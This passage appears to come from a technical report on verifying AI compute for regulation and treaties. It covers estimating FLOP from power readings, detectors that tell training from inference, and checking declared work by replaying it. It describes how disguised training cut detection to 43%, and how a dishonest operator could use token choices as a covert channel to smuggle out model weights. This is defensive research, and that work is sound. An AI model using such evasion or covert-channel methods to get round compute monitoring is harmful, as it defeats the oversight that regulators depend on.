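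DeepSeek's account of its own service allows a rough check of the 33 Wh estimate. If all 1,814 GPUs had drawn their maximum of 700 watts all day, they would have used 30.5 MWh, or 0.65 joules per output token, including the energy for processing the input. Doubling this to allow for host computers and cooling gives 1.3 joules. At that rate, 33 Wh would be enough to generate about 91,000 output tokens, as much text as a novel. The estimate therefore looks far too high for DeepSeek's own service, unless the answers to the long prompts were extraordinarily long. Other companies also host R1, and some may run it much less efficiently.

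The same account shows how much an estimate of energy per token depends on the number of users sharing a server. DeepSeek's customers received 20 to 22 tokens per second, while each decode server produced 14,800, so each server must have been handling about 700 requests at once. A customer who saw 21 tokens per second and assumed that eight users shared a server would overestimate the energy per token nearly 90-fold. The customer could not infer the right number from speed alone, because an operator could serve one user at the same pace with slower hardware.

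### Estimating training FLOP on two V100s

A verifier with access to the machines can calibrate an estimator on known work. In 2026 a researcher tried this for training on two V100s, an older type of NVIDIA GPU, joined by NVLink. The estimator could not see the training code. It used three readings from the GPUs: power, the share of time in which their memory was active, and the traffic between them. It first subtracted the energy that did not go into arithmetic:

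FLOP = (energy above idle − a × memory traffic − b × NVLink traffic − c × time) ÷ energy per FLOP

The researcher found a, b, c and the energy per FLOP by fitting the formula to training runs with known operation counts. The runs used small language models and random text, in 88 combinations of model size, text length and other settings. The researcher calibrated the formula on a random two thirds of the combinations, tested it on the rest, and repeated the random split 200 times.

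| Method | Median error |
|---|---|
| Formula with all three readings | 15.1% |
| Formula with power alone | 12.9% |
| Small neural network, using all three readings | 10.4% |
| Training altered to mislead the estimator | about 25% |

Adding memory and NVLink readings made the formula slightly worse, which suggests that a simple power meter could be enough for this kind of training. The last row shows the most successful of several disguises. In the worst case, the estimator missed 41% of the operations. The researcher designed both the estimator and the disguises, so a determined operator might find better disguises.

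An error of 10 to 15% is far smaller than the errors in most estimates of serving compute. But the calibration depends on the workloads. The experiment included only runs in which the GPU-utilisation counter averaged at least 80%, and all of them consisted mainly of large matrix multiplications. Under those conditions, each operation uses roughly the same amount of energy.

In a serving engine, however, the energy used per operation depends on how many requests are in flight. In the running example, the two H200s use about 1.3 joules above idle per teraFLOP with 171 requests in flight, and about 110 joules with one. An estimator calibrated on the full batch would overestimate the arithmetic for a single request by a factor of nearly 90. The 80% rule would not exclude this case, because the counter can read close to 100% with a single request.

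Adding the memory reading would not solve the problem. At the ideal limits, decode reads memory at full speed in both cases, so the formula subtracts the same amount from each. The remaining power differs by about 90 watts between a nearly idle arithmetic unit and one at 46% of its peak. A 5% error in the power reading, about 65 watts, would shift the estimate by about 650 teraFLOP/s. Calibrating on the same cards would reduce the error, but a change of model, precision or clock speed could easily change the power draw by more than 90 watts.

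The method is more likely to work on machines that run only prefill, where power rises with load almost to the maximum and the work resembles the forward pass of training. Nobody appears to have tested this V100 calibration on such a machine. On machines that run both prefill and decode, a verifier would need to know how many requests are being processed at once. With that number and the speed of each answer, the verifier could calculate the computation in decode without a power meter.

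### How the EU counts training compute

European law relies on developers' own estimates. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, which gives its developer additional duties. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines accept two main methods. One multiplies the number of chips, the training time, the peak rate and the average utilisation. The other calculates the operations from the model's design, for example as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Developers may choose their method, but the result should be accurate to within 30% in their best judgement.

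The guidelines thus leave utilisation for the developer to supply, and set no standard value for it. A developer can measure it during training, when the work is regular and the number of tokens is known. If an outsider has to assume a value, the resulting estimate could easily fall outside the 30% margin. If the true figure were 21%, as in the Beam pretraining run, assuming 40% would nearly double the estimate.

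The Act also counts some work that runs on a serving engine as training compute. Its recitals list synthetic data generation, in which a model writes text for training another model, alongside pretraining and fine-tuning. The 2 FLOP rule applies to generated text instead of the 6 FLOP rule, and utilisation depends on batch size, as in any other serving.

Suppose a developer uses the running example's model to generate a trillion tokens of training text. Ignoring prompts and attention, this takes 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1.4% of the threshold. If the engine kept 171 requests in flight, an estimate from chip time that assumed 40% utilisation would be 14% too low, which is within the margin. With 41 requests in flight, the same text would need nearly three times as many chip-hours, and the estimate would be 2.4 times the true figure.

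Counting tokens avoids this error if the developer keeps a record of everything the model generated. Developers often filter synthetic text and keep only the best. If they keep one answer in ten, an outsider who sees only the finished dataset would miss 90% of the computation used to generate it.

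## Telling training from inference when the engine is unknown

Under an agreement that restricts training but allows inference, the verifier only has to decide which of the two a GPU is doing. This is easier than estimating FLOP, because training has physical features that inference lacks. Several studies from 2026 report success rates above 95%, but the inference workloads they tested were mostly much simpler than those of a busy serving engine.

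### What marks training physically

Each training step begins with a forward pass, in which the model processes a batch of text much as it does in prefill. The backward pass that follows takes longer because, as Wang and colleagues explain, a typical layer needs two matrix multiplications instead of one. The optimiser then updates the weights, which takes little arithmetic but a lot of memory access, so memory bandwidth limits this stage and the GPU briefly draws less power.

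Large training runs also make power draw rise and fall in a regular cycle. Many GPUs calculate at the same time, exchange their results and start the next step together, so power is high during the calculation and falls during the exchange. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses published figures in which the cycle repeats about once a second, the calculation takes up 55 to 80% of each step, and power falls by about 30% during the exchange. Since all the GPUs change power together, the cycle should be visible on the meter of a whole building. On a single A100, which has no other GPUs to wait for, the cycle changed a draw of about 370 watts by only a few watts.

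A detector has to recognise training by the pattern of activity over time, because the level of activity is a poor indicator. Training takes about three times as much energy as a forward pass alone for the same number of tokens, but an outsider seldom knows the number of tokens. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 forward-only and other non-training configurations on an H100 and calculated how much arithmetic each did per byte of memory traffic. About a third fell within the range typical of training, and prefill with small GPT-2 models matched training almost exactly.

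### Five tests from 2026

Researchers have tried three approaches. The first is to train classifiers on labelled examples of training and other work, as Rahman and Tajdari, and Gargiulo and Kulp, did. The second is to compare a workload with a known reference. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the work an operator is allowed to do and flagged anything that differed from it. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning paper, measured how closely a workload resembles known training. The third is to search power readings for the rhythm of training, which Kimpson, Baker and Graham did with simulated readings.

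| Study | Reading | Main result | What stood for inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine telemetry signals, once a second | 98.2% accuracy | Many language models, up to 671 billion parameters; no serving engine named |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current drawn by one H200 | 97% accuracy | Forward passes over prompts, without decode; 4 to 21 billion parameters |
| Kimpson | Current drawn by one H200 | 188 of 188 hidden episodes found | Prefill and decode of one model with 168 million parameters |
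| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power of a building | At least 96% of training runs found | A formula for random fluctuations |
| *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* | Telemetry from one GPU | Inference clearly further from known training than other training runs were | Llama and Qwen models on one GPU |

### Classifiers built from labelled examples

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200. Training accounted for 867 runs and inference for 352, and the rest were other work such as rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They split the recordings into 30-second segments and computed 166 features for each, including averages, variability and signs of repetition. Their classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It was more than 99% accurate when the work was not disguised, even on GPU models it had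 not been trained on.

The classifier wrongly flagged 3.06% of the stretches that contained no training. A GPU that runs all day without training produces 2,880 such stretches, so at that rate it would set off about 88 false alarms a day. The errors probably cluster in certain workloads, in which case some GPUs would cause far more alarms than others. A verifier could require several flagged stretches in a row, but that would not help with a permitted workload that the classifier consistently mistakes for training.

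Serving many users at once could be such a workload. Rahman and Tajdari list this among the gaps in their tests, although their 264 language-model inference runs include production-size models such as DeepSeek-V3 and R1. Some of their features measure how much of the time a GPU is idle and how its memory use grows in the first 30 seconds. A busy engine has few idle moments, and vLLM reserves its memory at start-up. Both would change the features, but the study doesn't show whether they would change the classification.

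Gargiulo and Kulp took five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, and tested a classifier on models that were not in its training data. The optimiser update was the clearest sign of training. A much slower probe than theirs would probably be enough, because the classifier was still 94.6% accurate at 38,000 samples a second.

The inference runs were forward passes over 512-token texts, with the same batch size as in training. This is a clean test of the physical difference, because only the backward pass and the weight update distinguish the two workloads. However, the inference workload resembles that of a machine that only does prefill, whereas an ordinary server spends most of its time in decode. The test also includes none of the mixed steps that chunked prefill produces.

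The training examples were also easy to detect because every recording contained at least one complete optimiser update. In the 405-billion-parameter run on which the proposed bandwidth cap is based, a step lasts 6.2 seconds, so a five-second recording could miss the update, although it would still show part of the backward pass.

Kimpson rebuilt two versions of this classifier from the published recordings and applied them to new recordings of a much smaller model. Neither version classified decode as training. The version built from ordinary recordings flagged 2.4% of prefill as training, while the version that also had examples of disguised training flagged all of it. The rebuilt classifier was 91% accurate on the original data, compared with 97% for the original, so these results may not hold exactly for the original. They still suggest that the prefill machines in disaggregated serving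 are a likely source of false alarms, and that making a detector harder to fool can make it less reliable on permitted work.

Detection falls against some kinds of disguised training, in Rahman and Tajdari's hardest case to 43%.

### Comparison with recordings of known work

A verifier can recognise training without examples of everything an operator might run. The verifier in *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* had only recordings of Llama models in training. Training runs of Qwen, another family of language models, closely resembled these recordings, while inference and the training of an image-recognition network resembled them less. Training of BERT, an older kind of language model, was near the boundary for a match, so this method recognises training best when the run resembles the examples.

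Kimpson's method needs no examples of training, because it checks whether the GPU is doing what the operator declared. The verifier records the declared work on the operator's own GPU and fits a model to the recordings. Later, the monitor compares each five-second stretch with those recordings and raises an alarm when three of five successive stretches do not resemble them. Since the recordings come from the same GPU, the method does not have to work across different chips.

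The declared work consisted of prefill, decode and idling. On the test day, Kimpson inserted short periods of training, lasting between 5 seconds and 4 minutes, into declared inference. The monitor found all 188 that counted in the test, with a median delay of 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but only about 28 minutes of that was decode and the rest was idling, so the test is weak evidence of how often a working server would cause false alarms. None occurred during decode, but with so little data the true rate could be as high as 6.3 an hour.

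The result depends on complete and honest recordings. If the verifier fails to record one kind of declared work, the monitor usually raises alarms whenever the operator runs that work, which is inconvenient but makes the mistake obvious. For example, when the recordings contained only decode, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the GPU was idle.

Other mistakes produce no such warning. The method uses one set of recordings to learn what declared work looks like and another to set the alarm threshold. When Kimpson included idling in the second set but not the first, the threshold rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm on declared work. Training during the recordings can have the same effect. Kimpson therefore recommends that the verifier supervise the recordings and regularly run known training to check that the monitor responds. The working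 monitor flagged all the known training, while the one with the wrong threshold flagged 0.17%. This check can still miss a corrupted recording if the known training is easier to recognise than the hidden training.

Recordings also go out of date. A reference taken from about four minutes of decode flagged 11% of the rest of the same run and 29% of decode from other days as unfamiliar. The full method used recordings from several days and did not have this problem with decode.

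Kimpson's small model doesn't represent production decode well. At 16 bits, its weights take up 0.34 GB, which an H200 can read in 0.07 milliseconds. In the running example, two H200s take 14.7 milliseconds to read the weights once. In a model this small, the delay in launching programs on the GPU, rather than memory bandwidth, probably limits decode speed, so the current should follow a different pattern than in production.

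A production operator would also have much more to declare. The power pattern depends on the model, the number of requests being processed at once, the length of the texts and the precision of the weights, and a software update can change several of these together. Kimpson did not test how many recordings such a service would need. If a verifier had to make new ones after every update, the method would delay improvements to serving software that operators now make within weeks. Broader recordings would avoid some of that work, but hidden training might also match them.

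An alarm from this monitor means only that the work is undeclared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time while the GPU ran undeclared work unrelated to AI. An inspector would still have to find out what had happened.

### Searching for the rhythm on a building's meter

Kimpson, Baker and Graham's method searches a building's power readings for a repeating cycle, so it needs no access to individual GPUs. It allows for changes in the cycle's speed, because overheated chips or a busy network can slow a training run for minutes or hours.

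The method cuts five minutes of readings into overlapping frames of 16 seconds and calculates how strongly power fluctuates at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second (Hz). It then looks for a path from frame to frame that stays on strong frequencies without jumping around:

score = (sum of contrasts along the path − sum of frequency jumps) ÷ number of frames

The contrast is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the strength at one frequency and the median strength in that frame. A jump of 0.0625 Hz lowers a path's score by one unit. The method classifies the trace as training if the best path scores above a threshold. The threshold is set so that the best path exceeds it in 1% of simulated traces without a large training run.

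The method detected every simulated training run when the rhythm was steady and 96% when it varied most. A simpler test for one fixed frequency detected 98% of the steady runs but only 59% once the rhythm varied slightly. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Detection fell to 32% with one-second averages. The H100's default power reading is a one-second average, so it would be a poor input for this method.

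The simulated training steps repeat at 0.5 to 1.5 Hz. A 6.2-second step repeats at 0.16 Hz, which is below even the wider range that the method searches. A verifier could search lower frequencies by using longer frames, and the cycle might also show up at multiples of 0.16 Hz, but Kimpson and colleagues did not test either possibility on a run with steps this long.

The simulation of inference rests on less evidence than the simulation of training. Kimpson and colleagues assume that continuous batching leaves no steady rhythm, because requests join and leave the batch at every step. They represent decode as random fluctuations between 0.1 and 4 Hz and add short pulses of prefill at random times. They chose the size of these fluctuations themselves and have not checked the model against measured serving traces.

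Measurements of ordinary traffic are consistent with that assumption. Wilkins and colleagues found that each large change in a server's power coincided with a change in the number of active requests. Those changes should be irregular in ordinary traffic. When Wang and colleagues replayed steady chat requests, power was nearly flat.

### When serving has a rhythm of its own

When requests start and finish together, power can repeat with the batch-turnover period, which is roughly

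period ≈ prefill time for the group + answer length × time per decode step

A frequency of 0.5 to 1.5 Hz corresponds to a period of 0.67 to 2 seconds. All the periods that Wang and colleagues measured for Qwen3-32B were longer than 2 seconds, because every answer had 512 tokens. Shorter answers would shorten the period. The last column of the table lists the answer lengths that would bring it into the range of the simulated training, if the period shrank in proportion to answer length.

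| GPUs | Measured period | Frequency | Answer length for 0.5 to 1.5 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H200 | 11.1 s | 0.09 Hz | about 30 to 90 tokens |
| Two H200s | 6.5 s | 0.15 Hz | about 50 to 160 tokens |
| Four H200s | 4.2 s | 0.24 Hz | about 80 to 240 tokens |

Nobody appears to have tested this calculation with a meter. Prefill takes just as long when answers are shorter, so the true answer lengths would be lower than those in the table, especially with long prompts.

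Suppose a program uses the running example's two H200s to sort documents into categories, sending 32 requests at a time with 100 new prompt tokens each. At the ideal limits, prefill for the group takes 0.23 seconds and each decode step takes about 15 milliseconds. With 50-token answers, the cycle would repeat every 0.96 seconds, close to the once-a-second cycle of the simulated training. Any answer length between about 30 and 120 tokens would put the cycle's frequency between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz. The method's wider search range would include answers of about 25 to 210 tokens.

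Prefix caching makes such a case more likely, because long instructions shared by all requests add little prefill time. With 1,000 uncached tokens per prompt, prefill alone would take 2.3 seconds, and the cycle would be slower than 0.5 Hz however short the answers were.

A slower cycle could matter too, because short spikes that repeat every 4.2 seconds produce fluctuations at 0.24, 0.48, 0.71 and 0.95 Hz, and the last three are within the range that the method searches. Wang and colleagues saw such spikes on A100s, but only small ripples on H100s and H200s.

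A building's meter would register the rhythm only if many servers changed power in step. The combined swing of 100 servers would be 100 times that of one server if they were in step, but only about 10 times if each followed its own timing. Ordinary chat traffic doesn't synchronize servers, but a program that sends work to all of them at once and waits for the answers could.

Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that permitted inference can be periodic, for example during bulk evaluation or on busy groups of prefill servers. They also found that a single A100's own power management produced a cycle of 0.31 to 0.45 Hz whenever the load varied. They suggest that a verifier keep a list of known cycles for each site. For batch inference, this list would have to change with answer length.

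### Reinforcement learning mixes the two

Some training consists largely of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers to a set of tasks, a program or another model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The updated model then answers the next tasks. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) note in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* that developers often generate these answers with serving engines such as vLLM and SGLang.

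Generation takes a long time because it is limited by memory bandwidth and because, in the standard method, the update must wait for the longest answer. In one batch from Llama-3.1-8B in *EfficientRollout*, half of the answers finished within 10 seconds and 99% within 30, but the last took about 123 seconds. Generation time also grows with the number of answers, as *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) shows for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that one round of generation takes 15 to 20 minutes for a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model.

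The measured share of generation varies with the length of the answers and the work needed to score them. *RollPacker* (2025) gives a breakdown for a task in which another model judges the answers, and *History Rhymes* (2025) reports figures for mathematics and programming.

| Source | Setting | Share spent on generation |
|---|---|---|
| Gholipour and colleagues | Shorter answers, based on production traffic | 49% of time |
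| Gholipour and colleagues | Longer reasoning | 58% of time |
| *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* | Qwen2.5-1.5B on four A40s | At least 50% of time |
| *EfficientRollout* | Qwen2.5-7B, first 20 steps | 64% of time |
| *SortedRL* | Answers of up to 16,000 tokens | Up to 70% of computing resources |
| *RollPacker* | Another model scores the answers | 71% of time |
| *History Rhymes* | Answers of up to 16,000 tokens | 84% of time for programming, 91% for mathematics |
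| *History Rhymes* | Answers of up to 32,000 tokens or more | Over 95% of time |

Generation's share of the arithmetic is much smaller than its share of the time. Generating a token takes about a third as many operations as training on it, so if the update uses every answer once, generation accounts for about a quarter of the total, leaving out scoring and attention. In *RollPacker*'s breakdown, generation took 71% of the time and the update 22%. If both used the same GPUs, those GPUs did arithmetic about a tenth as fast during generation as during the update. Some methods discard many answers before the update. If only one in four remains, generation's share of the operations rises to 57%.

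Whether "much of the computation" is inference therefore depends on whether it is measured in chip time or FLOP. A detector that checks short stretches at random is sampling chip time, so it would find mostly inference. A detector that watches the same GPUs continuously should eventually see a training update.

Developers can also run generation and updates at the same time on separate machines. Gholipour and colleagues describe several such systems, including one tested on 1,024 H100s. The generating machines never run a backward pass or an optimiser update, so even a perfect classifier would label their work as inference. That label is correct for their arithmetic, but the machines are still part of a training run. Kimpson's comparison would have the same problem, because generation for training can match recordings of declared decode.

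Training still differs from ordinary serving in some ways. The tasks arrive as a group, the batch shrinks as answers finish, and the machines regularly receive new weights, which make any KV cache computed with the old ones out of date. Bulk evaluation shares the first two features, so frequent new weights are probably the best sign of training, but a power meter would not identify them. A network tap could detect the transfer, which would be 141 GB for a full copy of the running example's model. One system in Gholipour and colleagues' survey sends less, relying on the fact that fewer than 2% of the weights change per step.

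### Is the distinction still useful for regulation?

Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that rules based on training compute are becoming less effective because more and more capability comes from how people use a model. A model can reason for longer or try a problem many times, and software around it can give it tools and memory. As an illustration, Ansari suggests that repeated inference might let a model trained with 10^24 FLOP do what would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP lies between the two.

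Ansari compares compute thresholds from the EU, the former US executive order and the UK's emerging rules, none of which places obligations on inference itself. California's SB 53 also defines frontier models by their training operations. According to *flop around and find out llm training workload size*, a forum post, current AI laws provide no way to check the numbers that companies report. Better detection of training would help enforce such thresholds, but they would still not cover capability that a model gains after training.

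Defenders of thresholds reply that these were never meant to work alone. Ansari accepts that training compute is a useful first filter for models that deserve closer examination, and cites researchers who would combine it with capability tests and monitoring after release. Extra inference also needs a trained model to start from. Large training runs remain the natural thing to restrict in an agreement that aims to stop anyone from producing a much more capable base model.

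Regulating inference instead of training would not be easier to verify. Ansari examined 20 ways of governing inference and found that commercial technology already supports 15 of them. None was adequate against a state that runs the models itself and wants to evade the rules, which is the case a treaty verifier has to plan for.

The tools for detecting training are not ready for unknown engines either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) rated workload classification as deployable only where the operator cooperates, and noted that no published study gave false-positive rates for detecting training from power use. Later studies report these rates for single GPUs, single servers and simulated buildings, but not for a fleet of serving engines.

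Reinforcement learning is the hardest case for any rule that allows inference and restricts training. A regulator could instead count every operation that goes into a model, including generation. The EU's AI Act already does something similar for synthetic training data. To apply such a rule, the regulator would need to know what happens to the generated text, because the engine performs the same operations whether the text goes to a customer or to an optimiser.

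## Checking declared work by running it again

A verifier can learn more about a cluster's work if the operator declares each job and the verifier reruns some of them. If the declared model produces the recorded output from the recorded input, that part of the declaration was probably true. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* outlines such a system for a treaty between rival states. The system is only a design so far. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept it only if it costs less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%.

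### Recording traffic and checking a sample

The system starts with a tap on every cable between the cluster and the outside world. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a tap that collects packets into groups, calculates a hash of each group and sends the verifier only the hashes. The verifier can't reconstruct the text from a hash, and the operator can't change the text later without changing the hash. The operator receives a copy of everything the tap sends to the verifier, so neither side has to trust the other's chips. A check then takes five steps:

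1. The operator stores the full traffic and a list of the requests that each hash covers.
2. The verifier picks some hashes at random.
3. The operator sends the matching traffic, and the settings needed to repeat the work, to a guarded group of computers inside the data centre.
4. Those computers confirm that the traffic matches the hash, run the requests again and compare the results.
5. Only the verdict leaves the building.

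Suppose each hash covers 150 packets with one output token per packet, and the cluster sends a 120-token answer followed by a 70-token answer. The first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second, so the operator has to supply both prompts to reproduce it. Hashing fewer packets at a time would reduce the work per check but make their contents easier to guess. If a hash covered a single token in a predictable format, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens and see which one matched.

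Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would send at most 1,260 petabytes a year. Storing that data on hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data centre's cost. To keep the taps affordable, Cankaya's overview places them around whole pods of a few hundred chips, so that KV-cache transfers stay inside the pod and mostly text and files cross the boundary.

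The number of checks the verifier needs doesn't depend on the size of the cluster. If a share p of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them at random,

chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 3,000 checks, the chance of finding at least one false record is 95% when one record in 1,000 is false. In the running example, processing a 1,000-token prompt and its 200-token answer again takes 169 teraFLOP, so the two H200s could do 3,000 such checks in a little over four minutes at peak speed.

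The formula limits the share of false records, not the amount of false work. In a fleet of 200,000 GPUs, 0.1% of the work is the work of 200 GPUs. The formula also assumes that every check gives a conclusive answer, which is hard to achieve because of how serving engines batch requests.

### Why the same request can give different answers

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4:

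(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100 + 0.4 = 100

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 100 + 0.8 = 101

In the first line, the computer rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice. In the second, it adds the small numbers first and rounds 100.8 up to 101.

Each number that a matrix multiplication produces is a sum of many products, often thousands. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why the order of addition depends on batch size. A large batch has enough sums to occupy all the GPU's processing blocks, so each block can calculate whole sums by itself. A small batch would leave some blocks idle, so the program may split each sum between several blocks and add the partial results at the end. The resulting rounding differences are tiny, but they can change the choice between two tokens with almost equal scores, and the rest of the answer then continues from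 a different token.

Thinking Machines sent the same prompt, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times. The engine was set to choose the most likely token every time, yet it produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

Prefix caching and chunked prefill can also change the order in which numbers are added. Some attention programs process cached tokens separately from new ones, in blocks of fixed size. With blocks of 32 tokens, a 128-token text takes four blocks. If 80 of the tokens are cached and 48 are new, the program uses three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones, so it groups the numbers differently.

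In some systems, a result can depend even on the content of the other requests in the batch. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) tested models that turn text into lists of numbers for search. With one form of 8-bit arithmetic, which sets a common scale for the whole batch, the other inputs changed results by up to 0.03. With ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, changing the batch size changed results by only about one ten-millionth.

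### The cost of making every answer repeatable

Batch-invariant kernels add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines used them, all 1,000 of its answers were identical. In a speed test with Qwen3-8B on one GPU, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds in ordinary vLLM, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with a better attention kernel. The improved version still took 62% longer than ordinary vLLM. The loss of about 20% that Thinking Machines also reports is for matrix multiplication alone.

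Both major open engines now have such a mode. vLLM's *batch invariance* lists support for recent NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version for SGLang that builds on Thinking Machines' work. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), from Morph, a company that sells code-editing models, puts the overhead of full determinism at about 34%. The modes are also not fully reliable. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, by the engineer monishver11, traces an intermittent failure of vLLM's mode on L4 GPUs, where answers with and without speculative decoding should have matched but sometimes differed.

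These overheads are the main objection to requiring all inference to be repeatable. An operator with a 34% overhead would need about a third more GPUs for the same service, which is far above Cankaya's 10% limit. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues point out that batch-invariant kernels slow down all traffic, even requests that nobody needs to repeat. Switching off batching instead would be much worse, cutting throughput in the running example from 6,500 to 68 tokens per second.

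One reply is that better kernels can remove most of the overhead. DeepSeek reports that its V4 models run on batch-invariant kernels with minimal loss of speed. Another is that the verifier doesn't need batch-invariant kernels at all, as Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues. Ordinary kernels still give the same result every time if the batch has the same shape, so the operator can run the engine at full speed and record the conditions. The verifier needs to know:

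- the GPU model
- the exact weights, in the format the engine used
- how the operator split the model across GPUs
- the versions of all the software
- the batch size at every step

Only the batch size changes while the engine runs. In the running example, the engine performs about 38 decode steps per second with a full batch, so recording the batch size as a four-byte number at each step would add about 13 MB of data a day. If the engine mixes prefill and decode in one step, the operator also has to record the phase and text length of each request.

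Cankaya tested this with unmodified vLLM and another common inference program, Hugging Face Transformers. With all conditions fixed, repeated runs matched bit for bit, even on different cards of the same GPU model. The exceptions were some models with integer weights, whose kernels let processing blocks add their results in whatever order they finished. One such model became repeatable when Cankaya switched to a different kernel.

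A verifier may not have the operator's type of GPU, or may not trust it. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates the GPU's rounding. For Qwen3-4B, it reproduced every number that four types of NVIDIA GPU computed in the feed-forward part of a layer, the part outside attention. In a test of attention on a 4,000-token text, it matched all 71 million numbers checked. The program doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which most leading laboratories use. It is slow, but Cankaya estimates that a few dozen server processors could check about 3,200 typical requests a day for a model with 100 billion active parameters.

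Recording the conditions answers the cost objection for engines with repeatable kernels. It hasn't been tested at production scale, and an operator would have to keep accurate records through every software update.

### Accepting small differences

A verifier can also tolerate rounding differences and test whether they are larger than they should be. This works even when the operator and verifier use different GPUs. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, make use of the way engines such as vLLM choose tokens. The engine adds random noise to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a starting number called a seed, so a verifier with the same seed can generate the same noise. Over 98% of the verifier's tokens then match the operator's. Where they differ, the test measures how far the operator's token fell short:

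difference = verifier's top total − total for the operator's token

The verifier averages this over many tokens and compares the result with the average for honest runs. Karvonen and colleagues tried the test on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using about a million output tokens for each setup. In the best case, it detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting an 8-bit KV cache typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The test could also help someone estimating computation, because both settings change how many requests fit on a GPU.

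The test needs the model's weights and, for ordinary traffic, the operator's seeds. It is also weaker when honest runs come from different types of GPU. With mixed GPUs, the standard version could no longer detect a small change in Qwen3-30B-A3B's sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens. Karvonen and colleagues haven't tested it with speculative decoding.

A verifier can detect changes with fewer tokens by comparing activations, the model's intermediate numbers. TOPLOC, an earlier method, records the 128 largest activations in the final layer once every 32 tokens. Each record takes 258 bytes, or about 8 bytes per token, according to *VeriLLM* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2025). Activation-DiFR, an alternative from Karvonen and colleagues, compresses the activations with a random projection and needs as few as two tokens to detect 4-bit weights. The table shows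 how much data each method needs to detect an 8-bit KV cache almost perfectly, with the best settings found for each.

| Model and GPUs | Activation-DiFR | TOPLOC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, operator and verifier on H200s | 0.31 bytes per token | 0.63 bytes per token |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, operator and verifier on H200s | 0.28 bytes per token | 0.56 bytes per token |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, operator on A100s, verifier on H200s | 7.3 bytes per token | 32 bytes per token |

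Activation records show that a text and a set of activations match, but the operator could take text from elsewhere and run it through the model afterwards to produce the right activations. The seed test avoids this weakness because it also checks how the engine chose each token.

All these methods can process the prompt and answer together in one prefill pass, because the verifier already knows the answer. The *VeriLLM* paper puts the work of checking at about 1% of the original inference. In the running example, the saving depends heavily on batching. Checking the 1,200-token request takes at least 0.09 seconds, or 3% of the 3 seconds the request takes when it runs alone on the GPUs. When 171 such requests run at once, each accounts for only about 0.1 seconds of the GPUs' time, so checking a request takes nearly as much of that time as running it did. Exact replay can't use a single prefill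 pass with ordinary kernels, because prefill and decode round differently.

Tolerant tests also raise false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues evaluated their tests at a false-positive rate of 1%, at which 3,000 separate checks of honest work would raise about 30 alarms. A dishonest operator could also hide information in the choices that the test accepts. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this at 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

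### Cryptographic proofs

With a cryptographic proof, the operator can show, without revealing the weights, that a model produced an output, and the verifier doesn't have to repeat the work. But producing a proof typically takes at least 1,000 times as much computation as the original task, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026). A system called zkLLM took more than 13 minutes on an A100 to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens.

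Random sampling makes even this practical. Cankaya's overview calculates that 100 GPUs in a fleet of 200,000 could produce proofs for about 11,000 requests a day. If all the proofs succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests were false. For a model 100 times as large, the same number of proofs would need ten times as many GPUs. But the proofs use integer arithmetic, so their results don't exactly match those of a GPU.

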